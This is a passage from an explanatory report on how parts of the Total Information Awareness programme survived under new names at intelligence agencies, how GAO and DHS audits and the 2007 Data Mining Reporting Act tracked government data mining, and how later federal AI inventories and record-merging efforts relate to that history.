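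Homeland Security did respond but never verified its entries, which include two of the four closest matches. Its entries also omit CAPPS II, a planned system for screening airline passengers. The Congressional Research Service (2006) listed CAPPS II and TIA among the data-mining projects that had most interested Congress, and noted that the government later cancelled CAPPS II in favour of Secure Flight. GAO's auditors probably found CAPPS II when they searched periodicals, but they would not have added it without the department's agreement. Their report does not explain the omission.

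If the survey excluded classified work, as Nextgov reported, that would explain many of the gaps. But the inventory includes some intelligence work, since it lists four Defense Intelligence Agency tools. A missing programme could therefore be classified, unreported or nonexistent, and the inventory does not show which.

### What reporters found

Three months before GAO published its survey, the Associated Press story *Pentagon's terrorism research lives on at other agencies* (Sniffen, 2004) reported that some of Poindexter's projects had moved to intelligence offices. It cited congressional, federal and research officials. The congressional officials would not say which projects had moved. People with direct knowledge of the contracts said that the surviving projects included some of the 18 in Evidence Extraction and Link Discovery, the part of TIA that developed software for finding connections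 among people, organisations and events.

Some of this research had little to do with private records. David Jensen, one of the 18 researchers, developed his methods on a database of physics papers and another of films, and tried to predict which films would earn more than $2 million on their opening weekend. Poindexter's staff liked the work because the data had the same structure as data on terrorism. Privacy advocates worried that an agency could later use such tools on any database.

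ARDA also had its own similar programme, Novel Intelligence from Massive Data, which awarded $64 million in contracts in September 2002. That was a year before the ban, so the programme cannot have been a way around the ban. At least six of the contractors also worked on TIA. Sniffen described the programme as separate from TIA, although former officials later called it a spin-off of Poindexter's work. ARDA said it gave its researchers no government or private data.

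Poindexter confirmed in CSO's *The Short Life, Public Execution and (Secret) Resurrection of Total Information Awareness* (2004) that parts of TIA had moved to the classified annex of the defence budget, and said that their new location was secret.

In February 2006, Shane Harris reported in the National Journal that two major parts of TIA had gone to ARDA under new names. The prototype system that would tie the various tools together became "Basketball", and Genoa II, a project to help analysts and policymakers anticipate attacks, became "Topsail".

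Documents support much of this. Hicks & Associates, a consulting firm, won a $19 million contract in late 2002 to build the TIA prototype for DARPA. After Congress cut off TIA's funding, Brian Sharkey, an executive at the firm, wrote to subcontractors that "a new sponsor has come forward" and that they would now call the work Basketball. Another employee reminded staff to refer to TIA as terminated. A public Pentagon document shows that Basketball had funding until at least September 2004 and was being tested at a centre that ARDA ran jointly with Hicks's parent company. The document describes Basketball in exactly the same words as the 2002 contract. In October 2005, a government press release announced a $3.7 million contract for Topsail, in language almost identical to earlier descriptions of Genoa II.

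Unnamed sources supplied the remaining links. Sharkey's message did not identify the new sponsor, but Harris's sources said it was ARDA, and the location of the tests also points to ARDA. Intelligence sources confirmed that Topsail was Genoa II. Harris inferred that the new names were meant to conceal the projects, qualifying the claim with "apparently".

A second article, Harris's *Two controversial counter-terror programs share parallels*, reported in June 2006 that ARDA had also taken over TIA's experimental network, which had 320 users by August 2003. ARDA renamed it the Research Development and Experimental Collaboration (RDEC) and kept the old schedule of experiments. By December 2004 the NSA had at least 15 nodes, the computers that connected an agency to the network.

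Lewis Shepherd, who headed a research group at the Defense Intelligence Agency, openly praised the RDEC network for bringing analysts from different agencies together on counterterrorism, and said that it let them run repeated keyword searches on many streams of data. His agency was among the network's largest users in 2006 and had taken part in the experiments under TIA. Yet none of the four tools it reported to GAO is described as a shared network. Its officials may have thought the network belonged to DARPA or ARDA, or they may have left it out because it was classified.

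ARDA dropped a multimillion-dollar effort to develop privacy protection and abandoned plans for audit trails, permanent records that would have exposed misuse by analysts. Harris does not name a source for this, but Poindexter had made a similar point to CSO two years earlier. He noted that the Palo Alto Research Center, which was designing a privacy filter for TIA searches, had publicly acknowledged the end of its contract. The public outcry over privacy had thus helped end the privacy research, while work on the search tools continued in secret.

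The reporting does not show that anyone used TIA's tools on the general population's purchases and travel records. Robert Popp, Poindexter's former deputy, described a narrower use. He said that in 2003 military interrogators at Guantanamo Bay ran hundreds of interrogation reports through link-analysis software to find connections among detainees. Popp thought it plausible that similar tools could help the NSA's warrantless eavesdropping programme, which had become public by 2006, but did not know whether the agency used them that way. Two former officials told Harris that the NSA had tried some TIA tools on its own data, and one said the tools crashed under the load.

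### A shell game or an authorised programme

Steven Aftergood of the Federation of American Scientists, who tracks intelligence agencies, told Sniffen that "the whole congressional action looks like a shell game". He thought there might be just enough difference for officials to claim they had ended TIA while practically identical work continued. The matching contract language that emerged two years later supports his view that the work continued.

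But Congress had allowed for some of this. Section 8131 exempted certain counterterrorism tools for foreign intelligence. Press coverage of the deal, carried by OODA Loop, reported that negotiators had left other offices free to use some or all of the software to gather intelligence on foreigners or on US citizens abroad. *NSA Warrantless Wiretapping and Total Information Awareness* (Schneier, 2006) quotes a Technology Review article in which people who had seen the classified annex said that it kept money for TIA's components if they moved to other agencies, and limited their use to military or foreign intelligence purposes against non-US citizens. If that account is right, the transfer was lawful and the negotiators knew what they were allowing.

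It is less clear whether the rest of Congress knew. CSO reported in 2004 that a GAO attorney thought the continuing work might surprise even some members of Congress. At a hearing in February 2006, Wyden, who had led the campaign against TIA and sat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, asked whether several of Poindexter's projects had moved to intelligence agencies. John Negroponte, the director of national intelligence, and Robert Mueller, the FBI director, said they did not know. General Michael Hayden, Negroponte's deputy and a former director of the NSA, replied, "I would like to answer you in closed session." Democracy Now!'s *Total Information Awareness Lives On Inside the National Security Agency* includes the transcript.

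Harris reasonably presumed that Hayden's private answer was yes, but the programmes' locations were classified, so Hayden could hardly have discussed them in public whether or not anyone had broken the rules. Wyden's question is more informative. He may have known the answer and wanted it on the record, but if he did not know it, even a member of the committee that oversees intelligence had not learned where the work had gone.

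The authorised-programme reading seems to explain the law better, though "shell game" seems to describe fairly what the public saw. Neither means that all of TIA survived. The National Journal wrote that funding for the key projects "remained intact", but the president of one contractor, Cycorp, told Sniffen that the shutdown had left a seven-figure hole in its budget. By February 2006 Topsail was also "in the process of being canceled due to lack of funds", according to a spokesman for the Air Force laboratory that managed its contracts.

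The aim of finding terrorists by their patterns of behaviour continued after these projects ended. In October 2006, *Total Information Lives Again* (Waterman 2006) described Tangram, a new system under Negroponte's office with a planned budget of $49 million over four years. ARDA, by then part of the same office, would oversee it. Two of the three firms with the first contracts had worked on TIA, and the third had worked on TIA's predecessor, Genoa. Tangram was supposed to search large stores of data for signs of terrorist planning, and its designers hoped it would score large numbers of people for suspicion at once. An unnamed intelligence official said that the tests used only artificial data and Pentagon intelligence, within the rules on information about Americans.

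According to a technical guide the Air Force had posted for Tangram's contractors, existing tools did well at tracing the associates of known terrorists, but a single query could take days or weeks. The Air Force also acknowledged in the guide that "we cannot readily distinguish the absolute scale of normal behaviors", which an analyst would need to do before calling anyone's behaviour suspicious. Three years after Congress cut off TIA, intelligence agencies were still paying for research on pattern-based search but could not make it work reliably.

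## What later audits and reporting laws added

In August 2005 GAO, by then renamed the Government Accountability Office, published the second report that Akaka had requested, an audit of five data mining efforts that used personal information. Auditors could ask agencies for documents and interview the people who ran a system, while reporters had to piece together TIA's fate from contract papers and unnamed officials.

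### Five efforts examined closely

GAO picked the five from the 122 efforts in its 2004 inventory that used personal information. It excluded scientific and human resources work, then looked for operational efforts that used personal identifiers and data from another agency or a private company. It chose no more than one per department or agency. Eleven entries seemed to qualify, but when the auditors checked them with the agencies, several no longer met the criteria. Some of the inventory had therefore gone out of date quickly or had been wrong from the start.

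The audit differed most from the 2004 survey on the FBI's Foreign Terrorist Tracking Task Force, whose entry was one of the four that most resembled TIA. In 2004 the FBI described a single data mart for finding evidence of unlawful entry. GAO found two systems, one of them classified, which drew on about 30 government sources, 11 commercial and four international. Analysts often worked from names. When a foreign government sent a list of possible suicide bombers, for example, they looked for people in the United States with similar names and other identifiers. But sometimes they started from a threat, looked for people able and motivated to carry it out, and sent investigators the names of those who matched the threat profile.

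That was much closer to a pattern-based search than anything in the 2004 entry, but still narrower than TIA, because the analysts compared their leads with databases already linked to terrorism and used personal identifiers when they requested commercial data.

In 2004 the IRS listed its Reveal system as a planned tool against financial crimes such as tax evasion, so anyone who filtered that year's inventory for counterterrorism would have missed it. When Reveal began operating in February 2005, its purposes included detecting terrorist activity. It held counterterrorism data alongside tax records and banks' reports of suspicious transactions, and users could search for a known person or for suspicious patterns.

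Agriculture's entry, "CAE", turned out to be the Center for Agribusiness Excellence at a Texas university. The center searches for crop insurance fraud. Its analysts write scenarios, such as farmers who claim for losses seven years in a row, or farmers, insurance agents and adjusters whose behaviour suggests collusion. They test and refine each scenario on existing records, and a review team approves or rejects it. Farmers who match an approved scenario may receive a letter announcing an inspection. Officials told GAO that the letter alone often prevented a false claim, and that the system had avoided more than $340 million in costs.

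This resembles how TIA's red teams would have imagined attacks, but the method suits fraud much better. Insurers can test a scenario against many past claims, and a wrongly flagged farmer faces a farm inspection rather than a terrorism investigation.

The other two efforts were more routine. The State Department used Citibank's Ad Hoc Reporting System to monitor employees' purchase cards. The Small Business Administration (SBA) used its Loan Monitoring System to predict which loans would fall behind on payments. In 2004 the SBA said that the system did not use individual credit scores. GAO found that the SBA's contractor did use credit bureau data on business owners, such as recent missed payments, but removed personal identifiers before passing on the results.

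### How the agencies did

GAO tested the agencies against three main laws. The Privacy Act of 1974 requires an agency to announce what personal records it keeps, let people see and correct their own, explain why it is asking for information, and keep its records accurate and secure. The Federal Information Security Management Act of 2002 adds detailed security duties. The E-Government Act of 2002 requires an agency to write a privacy impact assessment, which analyzes a system's privacy risks, before it builds or buys a system that handles personal information.

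| Agency and 2004 entry | Public notice | Access to own records | Explanation when collecting data | Security steps | Privacy assessment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agriculture: CAE | Late | Exempt | Partial | Partial | Incomplete |
| FBI: Foreign Terrorist Tracking Task Force Activity | Yes | Exempt | Exempt | Most | None |
| IRS: Reveal | Yes | Exempt | Exempt | Partial | Incomplete |
| SBA: Loan Monitoring System | Mostly | Yes | Yes | Most | Incomplete |
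| State: Citibank's Ad Hoc Reporting System | No | Yes | Mostly | None | Not required |

No agency met every requirement. State's worst results were partly the fault of the General Services Administration (GSA), which runs the government-wide card programme. GSA had not published a notice about the card records and relied on the banks for security. The law did not require a privacy assessment of the FBI's systems because they were national security systems, but the bureau's own rules did. Officials blamed competing priorities and had no date for finishing the assessment.

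The exemptions may matter more than the failures. The FBI and the IRS lawfully exempted their systems from the duty to keep records accurate, relevant, timely and complete. The FBI argued that information that seems irrelevant at first may become important later in an investigation. Both agencies could let people see their records when this would not harm an investigation, but did not have to. An agency could therefore comply with the Privacy Act while searching for terrorists in records that contained errors, and a person it wrongly matched might never find out.

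GAO made 19 recommendations, mostly about completing privacy assessments, tightening security and giving people proper notice. State and the SBA generally agreed with theirs, and Justice, the FBI's parent department, had no comments. Agriculture accepted most of its recommendations but said that it already tested its system and validated its data. Treasury promised a new assessment of Reveal once the system was operational, although the law requires one beforehand.

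GSA mostly disagreed. It argued that the card programme captured no personal information, even though State looked up the records by employees' names. By December 2006, three of the four agencies that GAO had told to complete or revise a privacy assessment reported that they had acted.

The audit describes each system in far more detail than the survey did, including its sources, its types of search and its compliance with the law. But GAO warned that five efforts selected in this way could not represent data mining in general. Their results can't be used to estimate a compliance rate for the other 117 efforts that used personal information, and only the survey can show how common data mining was. The audit also covered only one of the four entries closest to TIA.

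### A second count at Homeland Security

The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) was responsible for two of those four entries. Of its 14 unverified entries in 2004, 11 were operational and three were planned. Four of the 14 had counterterrorism as their stated purpose.

The DHS Office of Inspector General's *Survey of DHS Data Mining Activities* (2006) identified 12 counterterrorism systems, nine operational and three in development. The auditors searched a departmental database of computer systems by keyword, removed administrative systems and asked each part of the department to correct the list. They also interviewed managers and reviewed technical documents, so they relied less than GAO had on what officials volunteered.

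None of the 12 appears by name in the 2004 inventory. Some were probably new, and the inspector general used a broad definition that covered "knowledge discovery, predictive modeling, and analytics". One of the 12, for example, helps staff compare a suspect passport with genuine ones. The rise from four counterterrorism systems to 12 therefore does not measure growth.

But some of the missing systems predated GAO's survey. One system for detecting money laundering came from the old Customs Service, which became part of Homeland Security in March 2003, before the survey began. The Automated Targeting System, which assesses the risk of cargo and travellers, is a clearer case. The 2004 inventory omits its two main cargo modules, which had been running since 1997, according to the Congressional Research Service. The department later reported both modules as data mining.

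Several of the 12 systems held or searched a lot of personal information. Investigators used NETLEADS to search 50 million indexed names, along with intelligence and investigation reports. The Numerical Integrated Processing System let analysts compare passenger, financial and commercial records to find anomalies that might indicate crime or terrorism.

The DHS Office of Inspector General also found that a cargo-screening system had no automated way to measure its error rates. Customs officers might therefore be unable to tell whether the system's rules worked, which is a serious gap in any system that looks for rare threats.

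### ADVISE

The most ambitious of the 12 systems was ADVISE (Analysis, Dissemination, Visualization, Insight, and Semantic Enhancement). GAO reported in February 2007 that Homeland Security had spent about $40 million on it since 2003. ADVISE is also missing from the 2004 inventory, even though the inventory covered planned systems.

ADVISE would load databases, watch lists, emails and news reports into a common format. It would join the facts into a large graph, with people, places, organisations and events as points and their relationships as lines. Analysts could look up a person, search for a pattern or set a standing alert. GAO's example was an alert for everyone travelling from the United States to the Middle East in the next six months.

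This is a better example, in aim and design, of TIA-like work outside DARPA than anything in the 2004 inventory. But the resemblance does not show that Homeland Security inherited any of DARPA's software.

The department had added security controls to ADVISE, such as access limits and usage logs, but had not assessed the privacy risks. Officials thought an assessment unnecessary because the tool itself contained no personal data. GAO disagreed because the department planned to use the tool on personal data. It warned that ADVISE could link innocent people to terrorism or confuse people with similar names, and that adding protections later could be expensive. GAO recommended an immediate assessment, and the department generally agreed.

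By then the department had spent $12.15 million of the $40 million on pilot projects and test versions. An internal review found that pilots had used data on real people without the required privacy safeguards. The department suspended ADVISE that summer and abandoned it in September 2007.

GAO was still finding problems with oversight in 2011, when it examined how Homeland Security evaluated six data-mining systems. None of the programme offices had carried out all the key steps. Four had done most of the privacy evaluation, but only one had done most of what was needed to get senior officials' review and approval.

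### The 2007 reporting act

The Federal Agency Data Mining Reporting Act became law in August 2007 as part of a larger act implementing recommendations of the 9/11 Commission. It requires the head of any federal department or agency that uses or develops data mining to report on it to Congress every year. The report must describe each activity's purpose, technology and data sources, and assess how well it works and how it affects privacy. Agencies must make their reports public, but can put classified and other sensitive details in a nonpublic annex.

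The Act's definition of data mining is much narrower than the one GAO used in 2004. It covers only pattern-based searches of databases for signs of terrorist or criminal activity. A search does not count if it uses a specific person's identifiers to retrieve information, or if its only purpose is to detect fraud, waste and abuse in government programmes or to protect government computers.

The Act requires agencies to report pattern-based searches, which the 2004 survey did not record separately, but it leaves out most of what the survey counted. Only 29 of the 199 efforts had crime or terrorism as their stated purpose, and many of those probably involved looking up known people. A few efforts with other labels, such as tax compliance, might also qualify. Of the five efforts that GAO audited, only the FBI's and the IRS's seem likely to qualify, and only for their pattern-based searches. A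 short list of efforts reported under the Act is therefore not evidence that data mining has declined since 2004.

Officials also have to decide which systems fit a definition. Before the Act took effect, Congress had requested reports from Homeland Security, whose Privacy Office produced the *Data Mining Report* (2006) and the *2007 Data Mining Report* (2007). For the second, Congress supplied a definition that excluded searches using a specific individual's identifiers. The office reported the Automated Targeting System's cargo modules but not its passenger module because officers search for travellers by their travel documents, the Congressional Research Service explained. Yet the passenger module also produces risk assessments of travellers, which worried critics. In December 2008, reporting under the Act, the department gave the passenger module its own section in its *2008 Report to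 Congress*.

The exclusion of searches that start with a person matters even more for intelligence agencies. In his first report under the Act, in February 2008, the Director of National Intelligence noted that analysts often trace links outward from a known or suspected terrorist, and that the Act does not count this as data mining. Much of the surviving TIA research was on finding such links.

### AI inventories and merged records

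The nearest modern equivalent of the 2004 inventory is the list of AI uses that each agency publishes. A December 2020 executive order first required these lists. GAO reviewed them in December 2023 and counted about 1,200 current and planned uses at 20 agencies, but found incomplete or inaccurate data in 15 of the inventories. By the end of 2024, agencies had listed more than 1,700 uses. In July 2025 GAO reported that the number at 11 selected agencies had risen from 571 to 1,110 in a year.

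These totals do not continue the 2004 count, because AI and data mining only partly overlap. A chatbot that summarises documents uses AI but does not mine data, and an agency can match two databases without AI. The lists also have a familiar gap, since White House guidance from April 2025 exempts intelligence agencies and national security systems, and the Pentagon does not have to list its individual uses.

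The government has begun to merge more of the records that such tools could search. In March 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14243, on "eliminating information silos". It directed agencies to give designated federal officials "full and prompt access to all unclassified agency records" and to make data easier to share and consolidate. It also sought data from state programmes that receive federal money.

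The order's stated purpose was to find waste, fraud and abuse. GAO estimated in 2024 that fraud costs the federal government between $233 billion and $521 billion a year, and comparing databases can help detect it.

Critics, including privacy groups and unions that sued over access to records, object that people gave the government this information for other purposes. The Privacy Act restricts sharing between agencies partly for that reason. Critics also fear that combined records would be easier to misuse or steal, and that officials would use them for much more than detecting fraud. In April 2025 the Treasury agreed to share some taxpayers' addresses with immigration authorities. In June the Supreme Court let staff of the Department of Government Efficiency, the administration's cost-cutting team, see Social Security records while a lawsuit continued.

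Agencies would have to report little of this under the 2007 Act. It exempts searches made solely to detect fraud in government programmes, and it covers only pattern-based searches, which excludes looking up a named immigrant's address. Agencies would have to report a search of the merged records for unknown people who fit a criminal or terrorist profile, although they could put the details in a secret annex.
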